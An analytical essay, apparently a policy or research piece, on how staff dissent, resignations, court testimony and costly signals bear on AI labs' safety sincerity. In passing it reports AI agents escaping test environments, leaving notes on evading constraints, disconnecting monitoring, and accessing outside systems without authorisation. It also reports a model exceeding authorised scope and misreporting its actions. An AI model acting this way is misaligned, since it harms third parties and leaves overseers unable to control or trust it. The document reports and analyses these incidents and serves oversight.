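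Nobody outside the companies knows how many people leave over safety without saying so. On Trask's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees in July 2026. If a tenth of them leave in a year (an invented rate), that is 1,600 people, of whom three, Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon, made the statements described here. Those three statements are compatible with very different numbers of silent objectors. If 5% of the 1,600 had serious objections to how their company handled safety, 77 others kept quiet. If half did, nearly 800 others kept quiet.

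Kokotajlo gave Fortune a partial count of the departures in August 2024. He said that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, and that only about 16 were left. He did not think those who left had acted together, and described people individually giving up. Most of them had published nothing like Leike's thread. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and was estimating from outside, but if he was even roughly right, that year's public resignations were a small part of the departures.

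People who stay and people who leave differ in more than how worried they are. Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Coxon, who left, seems to hold similar views on the danger and on the race. A safety researcher can believe that the next model will be built anyway and that it is better to be there when it happens. Someone whose job is to train more capable models, as Coxon's was, can't justify staying that way as easily. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether it wouldn't have been better for everyone if Coxon had stayed and helped Anthropic from within. That depends on whether anyone there would have changed course because of him, which outsiders can't know. Savings, family and immigration status must also affect the choice. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the employer, for example, has much more to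 lose by quitting in protest.

Departures also change the balance of opinion among a company's remaining staff. In a hypothetical safety team of 100 people, 40 seriously disagree with leadership. Each year, 30% of the dissenters and 10% of the others leave. If the company hires no one, about 20 dissenters and 49 others remain after two years. The share who disagree has fallen from 40% to 29%, although no one has changed their mind. A staff survey would then show a more contented team than one taken two years earlier, and leadership could honestly report the improvement.

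## How the signals compare with what later came out

Leaks, court testimony and the labs' own corrections sometimes show what was going on inside a company when it published a document, or when someone resigned. An outsider can then check whether the earlier signal was right. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Staff seriously disagreed | Staff didn't seriously disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders saw a signal | The signal was right | The signal was a false alarm |
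| Outsiders saw nothing | The silence hid something | The silence was accurate |

The right-hand column is much harder to fill. One leaked email can prove that people disagreed, but almost nothing can prove that nobody did.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

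OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. The representative called the timing "squeezed" and recalled saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again", but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities ahead of time. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The two sides therefore agree about the schedule but differ on how much it mattered.

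OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o that August, about three months after the launch. It rated the model's overall risk as medium because of its persuasive abilities, and the other categories of catastrophic risk as low. The same test results would lead to the same ratings whether or not the testing was rushed, so a reader couldn't have told from the ratings that anyone had complained.

The Post also reported that the staff had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected to how OpenAI treated the procedure, and nobody in the article claimed that the model was too dangerous to release. So there was a real disagreement behind the silence about the schedule. This is one of the most certain cases, because OpenAI's own representative confirmed the main facts. There may well have been no disagreement to report about whether the model was safe enough.

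Departing staff gave readers a better picture than the card did. Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products", posted within days of the launch, looked more credible after the Post's report, although he had not mentioned GPT-4o's tests. That October, Fortune (2024) also reported, citing unnamed sources, that relentless pressure to launch products such as GPT-4o and o1 was straining OpenAI's research and safety teams.

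Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit on behalf of a Californian user, repeats the one-week claim and a quotation about the party from the Post's article. The complaint relies on the same people as the article, so it shouldn't be counted as a second source for either the claim or the quotation.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former executives, directors and staff testified about disputes that outsiders had known about mostly from anonymous accounts.

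The most useful testimony concerns a safety board that OpenAI had publicly described. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI wrote that it and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release.

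*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes testimony by Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need to go through the board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and got a different answer. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board anyway. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

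If Murati's account is right, what OpenAI had published about the board was true for this model, but only because an executive double-checked. Her account also conflicts with a claim by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Molo asked a paid expert witness to assume this, which doesn't make it evidence.

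The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey tells a similar story in a book. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

It is less clear that these were disagreements about safety. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. She was also part of leadership. Ilya Sutskever's 52-page memo to the board accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it.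 When the directors fired Altman in November 2023, they said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, and the testimony supports that reason. The Lines complaint goes further, saying the board fired him "over safety concerns". A narrower reading fits better, in which the directors didn't trust Altman and safety approvals were among the matters on which they needed to trust him.

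Rosie Campbell's testimony is closer to a researcher's dissent. Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and had watched the company turn from research towards products. When she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving the team, she left because she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the court that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

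Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, unlike people who talk to reporters. But Musk's lawyers chose which witnesses to call, and they wanted a story about betrayal. Some witnesses also had ties to one of the parties. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without properly informing directors, works at Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman disputed the criticism of his leadership when he testified.

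No court has decided who was right. Before testimony began in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

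### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that its public assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring were misleading. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

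If OpenAI ignored the signs, someone may have warned about them and been overruled, but if it missed them, there may have been no dissent to find.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's August report. According to Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, the company acknowledged there that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. That sounds more like a missed sign than an overruled objection. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general had listed other warning signs in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quoting unnamed people. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four people said the tests produced so much data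 that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. None of these accounts describes leadership refusing a researcher's request to stop.

The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. If Florida proves that, it would show that public silence hid internal dissent. The accusation alone doesn't establish that anyone gave such warnings.

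If internal warnings exist, California's lawyers may not have seen them. The lawyers complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". An objection that a researcher raised with a manager would be in internal messages. The lawsuit may eventually bring out such messages, since each side can usually demand documents from the other before trial.

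### The filters that nobody had objected to

The case of Anthropic's biological filters is different, because the people writing its risk report left the relevant systems out of their assessment. The filters are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but in the eleven months to April 2026 they did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. During that time, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

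The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Finding the problem afterwards required going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it corrected its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

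By then, Anthropic had used a model to search the contractors' side of every conversation for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, mostly from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that there were more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about.

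The lack of dissent about the filters in February doesn't show that staff were comfortable with leaving them off, because people can't object to something they don't know about. Whoever created the setting presumably knew what it did, but may not have known that 50,000 contractors were using it. Showing the full risk report to at least 200 employees, as promised, would not have helped, because the full version had the same gap.

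Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal documents and Slack channels, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the review describes the higher risk rating as "genuinely contested" within Anthropic, with senior staff on each side. The main change was to the risk from misaligned models, which Anthropic raised from very low to low while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The more cautious side seems to have won, which would mean that the dissenters were those who thought the risk was smaller, the reverse of what most readers look for.

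### Whether anyone warned Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had caused three security incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Casar sent Anthropic a list of questions on 10 August, and on 2 September he sent a second letter calling the reply insufficient. He said the questions Anthropic had not fully answered included whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen, and when the company's rules require staff to report an incident to leadership. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

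A clear "yes" or "no" on the warnings would have been valuable, since outsiders seldom get to ask about dissent so directly. The missing answer tells them little, because a company that had dismissed a warning would have a reason to avoid the question, but so would one that was still searching its records while METR prepared an outside review. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have singled out the question about warnings, since Casar counted a majority of his questions as not fully answered, including technical ones such as which models and test types the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered.

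### Placing the cases

| Case | Outcome | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation thread | Signal, with disagreement | Very sure |
| Altman's firing in 2023 | Signal, with disagreement, mainly among directors and executives | Sure about the distrust, less sure that safety was the main issue |
| Anthropic's risk rating in August 2026 | Signal, with disagreement | Fairly sure |
| Staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 | Signal, without known disagreement over a decision | Unsure, because the survey didn't ask about decisions |
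| GPT-4o's test schedule | Silence, with disagreement | Very sure |
| GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board | Silence, with disagreement between executives | Fairly sure, on one sworn account |
| Whether GPT-4o was safe to release | Silence, without disagreement | Unsure, on one news report |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Silence, probably because few people knew | Fairly sure |
| The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents | Impossible to place yet | |

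This table can't show how often silence hides dissent, because reporters and lawyers look for conflict and are much more likely to uncover a silence that hid something than one that didn't. Suppose a lab makes 20 releases, and staff seriously but silently disagree about five of them (the numbers are invented). If leaks expose two of the five and nobody writes about the 15 uneventful releases, an outsider knows of two silences, both of which hid a disagreement, even though the true rate is one in four.

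### Employee reviews at other companies

Researchers on corporate misconduct have a better way round this problem, because they can study many companies at once, including those where nothing went wrong. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used anonymous reviews that employees had left on the website Glassdoor. They worked in three steps:

1. They looked for words that appeared more or less often in reviews of a company in the years before it broke the law than in reviews of otherwise similar companies that didn't.
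2. They combined the word counts into an index of each company's misconduct risk, based on whether it had violations, how many, and how large the penalties were.
3. They tested whether the index predicted violations in data they had not used to build it.

The index predicted misconduct even after the researchers took account of company size, performance, press coverage, industry and earlier violations. It rose before misconduct came to light and fell during enforcement. It also predicted whistleblower complaints. The words that signalled trouble included "favoritism", "hostile", "strict" and "compliance", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Good Jobs First, which maintains the database of corporate violations that the researchers used. Few of the reviewers were reporting a crime, and they were mainly describing what it was like to work at the company.

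Research on financial fraud is consistent with this. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) found that employee ratings from the year of a fraud and the previous year predicted shareholder lawsuits and enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employees who were more likely to have private information lowered their ratings during the misconduct. A summary, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, puts the overall drop at 0.20 standard deviations, concentrated among older employees, those working in the headquarters' state and those more likely to be managers.

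A drop of that size is very hard to detect from a single review. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of those written during misconduct would fall below the normal average, compared with 50% at other times. One below-average rating therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.16, which would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of misconduct from 30% to only 33%.

Averaging 100 independent reviews reduces the random variation to a tenth of that in a single review. If a reader treats any average more than 0.1 standard deviations below normal as a warning, the warning would appear in about 84% of cases with misconduct and 16% of those without. It would therefore be about 5.3 times as likely in cases with misconduct, and would raise the same reader's estimate of the chance of misconduct from 30% to 69%. Real reviews would be less informative than this, because colleagues influence one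 another and a bad year for bonuses can upset everyone at once.

### What carries over to AI labs

Staff at an AI lab can probably also see pressure building before any harm occurs. GPT-4o's testers knew about the squeezed schedule two months before the public did. Campbell and Shang's index was most useful for predicting longer-term risk at companies with little history of misconduct, which is encouraging for a young industry. How well informed an employee is should matter at AI labs too, so a complaint about test schedules deserves more weight from someone who runs the tests than from someone in sales.

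The index would be hard to copy for AI labs. Building one takes many companies with known violations, and there are only a handful of leading labs, with few official findings against any of them. A company can also be a pleasant place to work and still test its models badly, so a word like "hostile" may be little help in judging whether its safeguards are adequate. A new index would need to be based on safety failures instead, and most of the known ones date from the past year or so.

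Pay could also make staff statements a less reliable signal. *Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds* reports that employees earned 5.9% more in years of ongoing financial misconduct. Firms may have been paying people to put up with problems, or may have paid more because they looked more profitable than they were. Ratings still fell in those years. At AI labs, where staff may own shares worth many times their salary, money could have a stronger effect on what people are willing to write.

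None of this research would have helped with Anthropic's filters. Reviews can only combine what employees know or sense, and employees see no sign of a problem when a setting silently disables both a safeguard and its logs.

An auditor who resigns is a closer parallel to a researcher who quits in protest, since both give up income and have seen the inside of the company. Neither departure proves wrongdoing, as auditors also drop clients that are too small or too likely to end up in court. But when an auditor leaves a company listed in the United States, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements over accounting from the previous two financial years. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the announcement is accurate, and publish the letter. A lab has no comparable duty when its head of safety testing resigns, so outsiders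 have to rely on what that person is willing and free to post.

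## What disagreement says about a lab's sincerity

If labs had to report disagreements the way companies do when an auditor leaves, outsiders would know much more about dissent but only a little more about sincerity, because a lab can keep or drop its commitments whether or not its staff agree. Senior staff at Anthropic disagreed about its August 2026 risk rating and the company published the less flattering rating, so its staff were divided without the company being obviously insincere. Unity is harder to interpret. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, reposts a commentary arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company really believes them, whereas OpenAI was "at war with itself" in the years after it released ChatGPT. The commentator adds that this belief excuses "decision after decision" that outsiders find bizarre. A company can sincerely believe in the danger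 and still treat it as a reason to set aside a commitment whenever the commitment becomes hard to keep.

### The publication penalty

A lab that publishes its disagreements looks more divided than one that keeps them private. Suppose two labs each have ten serious disagreements about safety in a year, and the first publishes eight of them while the second publishes one. Anyone who judges by the published disagreements will think the first lab is eight times as divided. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew what share of its disagreements each lab published, but they don't.

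Admitting errors also makes a lab look worse than one that never checked and so has nothing to admit. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

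Bad test results can also count against the lab that publishes them. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers learned from Anthropic's own system card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in a model's input and at handling the risk of self-harm. They criticised Anthropic for reporting these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and the criticism seems fair. They also pointed out comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, a comparison they couldn't make with a lab that had published nothing.

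Companies notice how the candid ones are treated. If the readers who care most about safety use each disclosure mainly to criticize the lab, they give it a reason to disclose less next time.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. A sincere company and an insincere one will both make such statements, so outsiders can't use them to tell the two apart.

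Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth 100 units to a lab, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A sincere lab also puts a value of 80 on the safety it gains by delaying a risky model, while an insincere lab puts no value on that. With these invented figures, each lab can work out whether an action is worth its cost:

| Action | Cost | Insincere lab's net gain | Sincere lab's net gain |
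|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of concern | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Delay the model briefly | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Delay it for longer | 150 | −50 | 30 |
| Delay it for very long | 200 | −100 | −20 |

Both labs will publish the statement and accept the brief delay, but only the sincere lab will accept the longer one. Neither will accept the longest delay, so a lab that refuses a very large sacrifice may still be sincere. A delay distinguishes the sincere lab from the other only if it costs between 100 and 180 units.

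The sincere lab would prefer to prove its sincerity while losing fewer than 150 units. A public promise can allow this as long as someone penalizes the lab for breaking it, because the lab then loses something only if it breaks the promise.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies this reasoning to AI. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) wrote the paper for policymakers who have to judge what governments and companies intend. In the paper's summary, CSET describes four kinds of costly signal:

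| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

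### GPT-4's system card and the delayed Claude

One of the paper's case studies compares OpenAI and Anthropic. Imbrie and colleagues counted the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 as a costly signal. It took time and money to produce, and OpenAI risked its reputation by describing its own model's bad behaviour. But they thought the card was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and seemed to make competitors rush.

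Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its model Claude until another company released a similarly capable one. Imbrie and colleagues interpreted the delay as a signal of restraint, showing that Anthropic was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". They classed what Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost.

Delaying a product is usually stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing a document, because a company spends very little on writing a system card compared with the revenue it gives up by holding back a popular product. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the young company gave up by waiting, or whether it could have run a mass-market product in 2022. If it couldn't, it gave up less than it appeared to.

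Toner was on OpenAI's board and worked at CSET, which she later led as interim executive director (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025). The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to her about the paper and told colleagues in an email that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". He was particularly worried because the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can judge AI developers' intentions.

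Most chief executives would object if a director publicly praised a competitor's restraint during a government investigation, so Altman's complaint is little evidence about OpenAI's sincerity. Toner made a more serious accusation in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. If that is true, it bears on whether the board could oversee him, including on safety. Toner was a director, so this was a dispute within OpenAI's leadership rather than dissent by a researcher.

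Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *The Deferral Trap*. The company published a 244-page system card for the model and gave selected technology partners access so that they could improve their defences first. Anthropic wrote in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model, according to a comment under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. The decision is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, but not that its written rules can make it do so.

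### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three earlier promises that seemed to cover the release. Google pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

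Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought labs that couldn't meet even their most basic commitments were releasing models too quickly. In mid-April, Google published a six-page model card, which critics called meagre.

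xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July with no system card at all. It had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the one in Seoul, which included transparency about risk assessments. xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Marks knew the subject but worked for a competitor. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

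Neither company seems to have faced much consequence for this beyond some bad press. But a safety report is among the easiest commitments for a lab to keep, so breaking it is more informative than keeping it. Suppose an insincere lab would miss such a deadline for three in five major releases, and a sincere but disorganised lab would miss it for one in five (both figures are invented). A missed deadline is then three times as likely from an insincere lab, and a reader who thought insincerity was 30% likely should raise that to 56%.

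### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an attempt to bind the company. GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The original wording was softer than that description. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

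Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either.
- Governments had been slow to act, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
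- One company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to achieve alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME a blunter reason, which was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

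Critics answer that a commitment matters most when competitors are ahead, because a company has little need to promise what is easy to do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's employees told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses listening to the sirens. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, one of its board members used the same image to describe what the company would no longer do.

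Anthropic changed the policy before the pledge had forced it to stop training anything, so nobody learned whether it would have stopped. It did accept some burden from earlier requirements. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. That same month, however, it made what it called a minor revision to the matching security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. This made the standard easier to meet just as it was taking effect for the company.

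Backing down also seems to have done Anthropic little harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Sales depend on many things, and the company may have lost recruits or trust without losing revenue. Still, if customers barely react to a broken pledge, the next pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity.

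The new thresholds have changed too. The February version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had always meant this. That may be true, but under the other reading the threshold might already have been met, because the median participant in the survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a productivity gain of 100%. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would better match the threat it was worried about.

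Not every change made things easier for the company. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It also stated explicitly that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

In the same month that it gave up the pledge, Anthropic held to a different position despite serious consequences. It refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic largely won in a district court in August, but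 an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. An insincere company would probably have accepted the government's terms. A lab's sincerity is therefore best judged one commitment at a time, because the same leaders held firm on military use and gave way on pausing.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two of them, one on staying within the scope users had authorised and one on reporting what it had done.

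The decision had real downsides for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit, partly because the company had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

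Jackson doubted that the announcement was meant to excite investors about a model too powerful to sell, as he expected cynics to claim, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A more plausible commercial explanation is that a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a poor product. After the Hugging Face attack, it could also have brought OpenAI more lawsuits. A company with no interest in safety might have shelved it for those reasons alone.

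The loss was also limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, planned to keep developing the same base model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also left GPT-6 Astra on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the table of invented costs, this decision is probably closer to the brief delay than to the longer one. The decision is evidence of sincerity, but an insincere company might have made it too.

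Outsiders have no record of whether OpenAI's researchers pushed for the decision or its product managers fought it, but they can still learn something about the company's sincerity from the decision itself.

### When a false statement can end in court

Law can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by punishing false statements. Suppose a lab would gain 100 units by falsely describing its safety tests as thorough. If there is one chance in ten that a court will find out and impose a penalty of 500, the expected cost is 50, so lying pays. If investigators can get internal documents and the chance rises to one in four, the expected cost is 125 and lying no longer pays. (These figures are also invented.)

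Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, falls under unusually strict rules. Under US securities law, buyers of newly issued shares can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one that readers need to avoid being misled, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The prospectus's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

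ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risks from AI. This is weak evidence of dissent, because the concerned insiders include the chief executive, Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Lawyers also have good reason to add such a sentence, because investors are much more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one.

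Specific admissions deserve more weight than general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It also conceded that capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures. Mowshowitz thought the company was still trying to sound normal, and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, investors heard less about that willingness than the public had. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus on the risks to people other than investors.

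Consumer-protection law covers statements to the public. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT has harmed children and other users, and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tests the product adequately. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. California made a similar accusation about misleading assurances a month later.

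OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for young users and would add more. The allegations may all concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. No court has ruled on them, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, which makes the suits look partisan. But the suits are a serious threat. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to young people.

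In cases like these, internal dissent could become direct evidence of insincerity. If a tester told leadership that the tests were inadequate and the company went on describing them as thorough, its lawyers would struggle to argue that the claim was an honest mistake. This risk gives managers a reason to discourage staff from putting objections in writing. A company that fears lawsuits over its safety claims can also make fewer of them, unless another law requires it to report.

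### Staff statements against kept commitments

Some readers regard staff statements as the best available evidence of a lab's sincerity. A lab rarely faces a situation in which keeping a commitment would require a large sacrifice, and by the time it fails to keep one, the harm may already have happened. Employees, like the testers of GPT-4o, often know much earlier whether managers treat a policy as binding or as an obstacle. Coxon, for example, could describe how Anthropic's staff justified racing, which test results would not have revealed.

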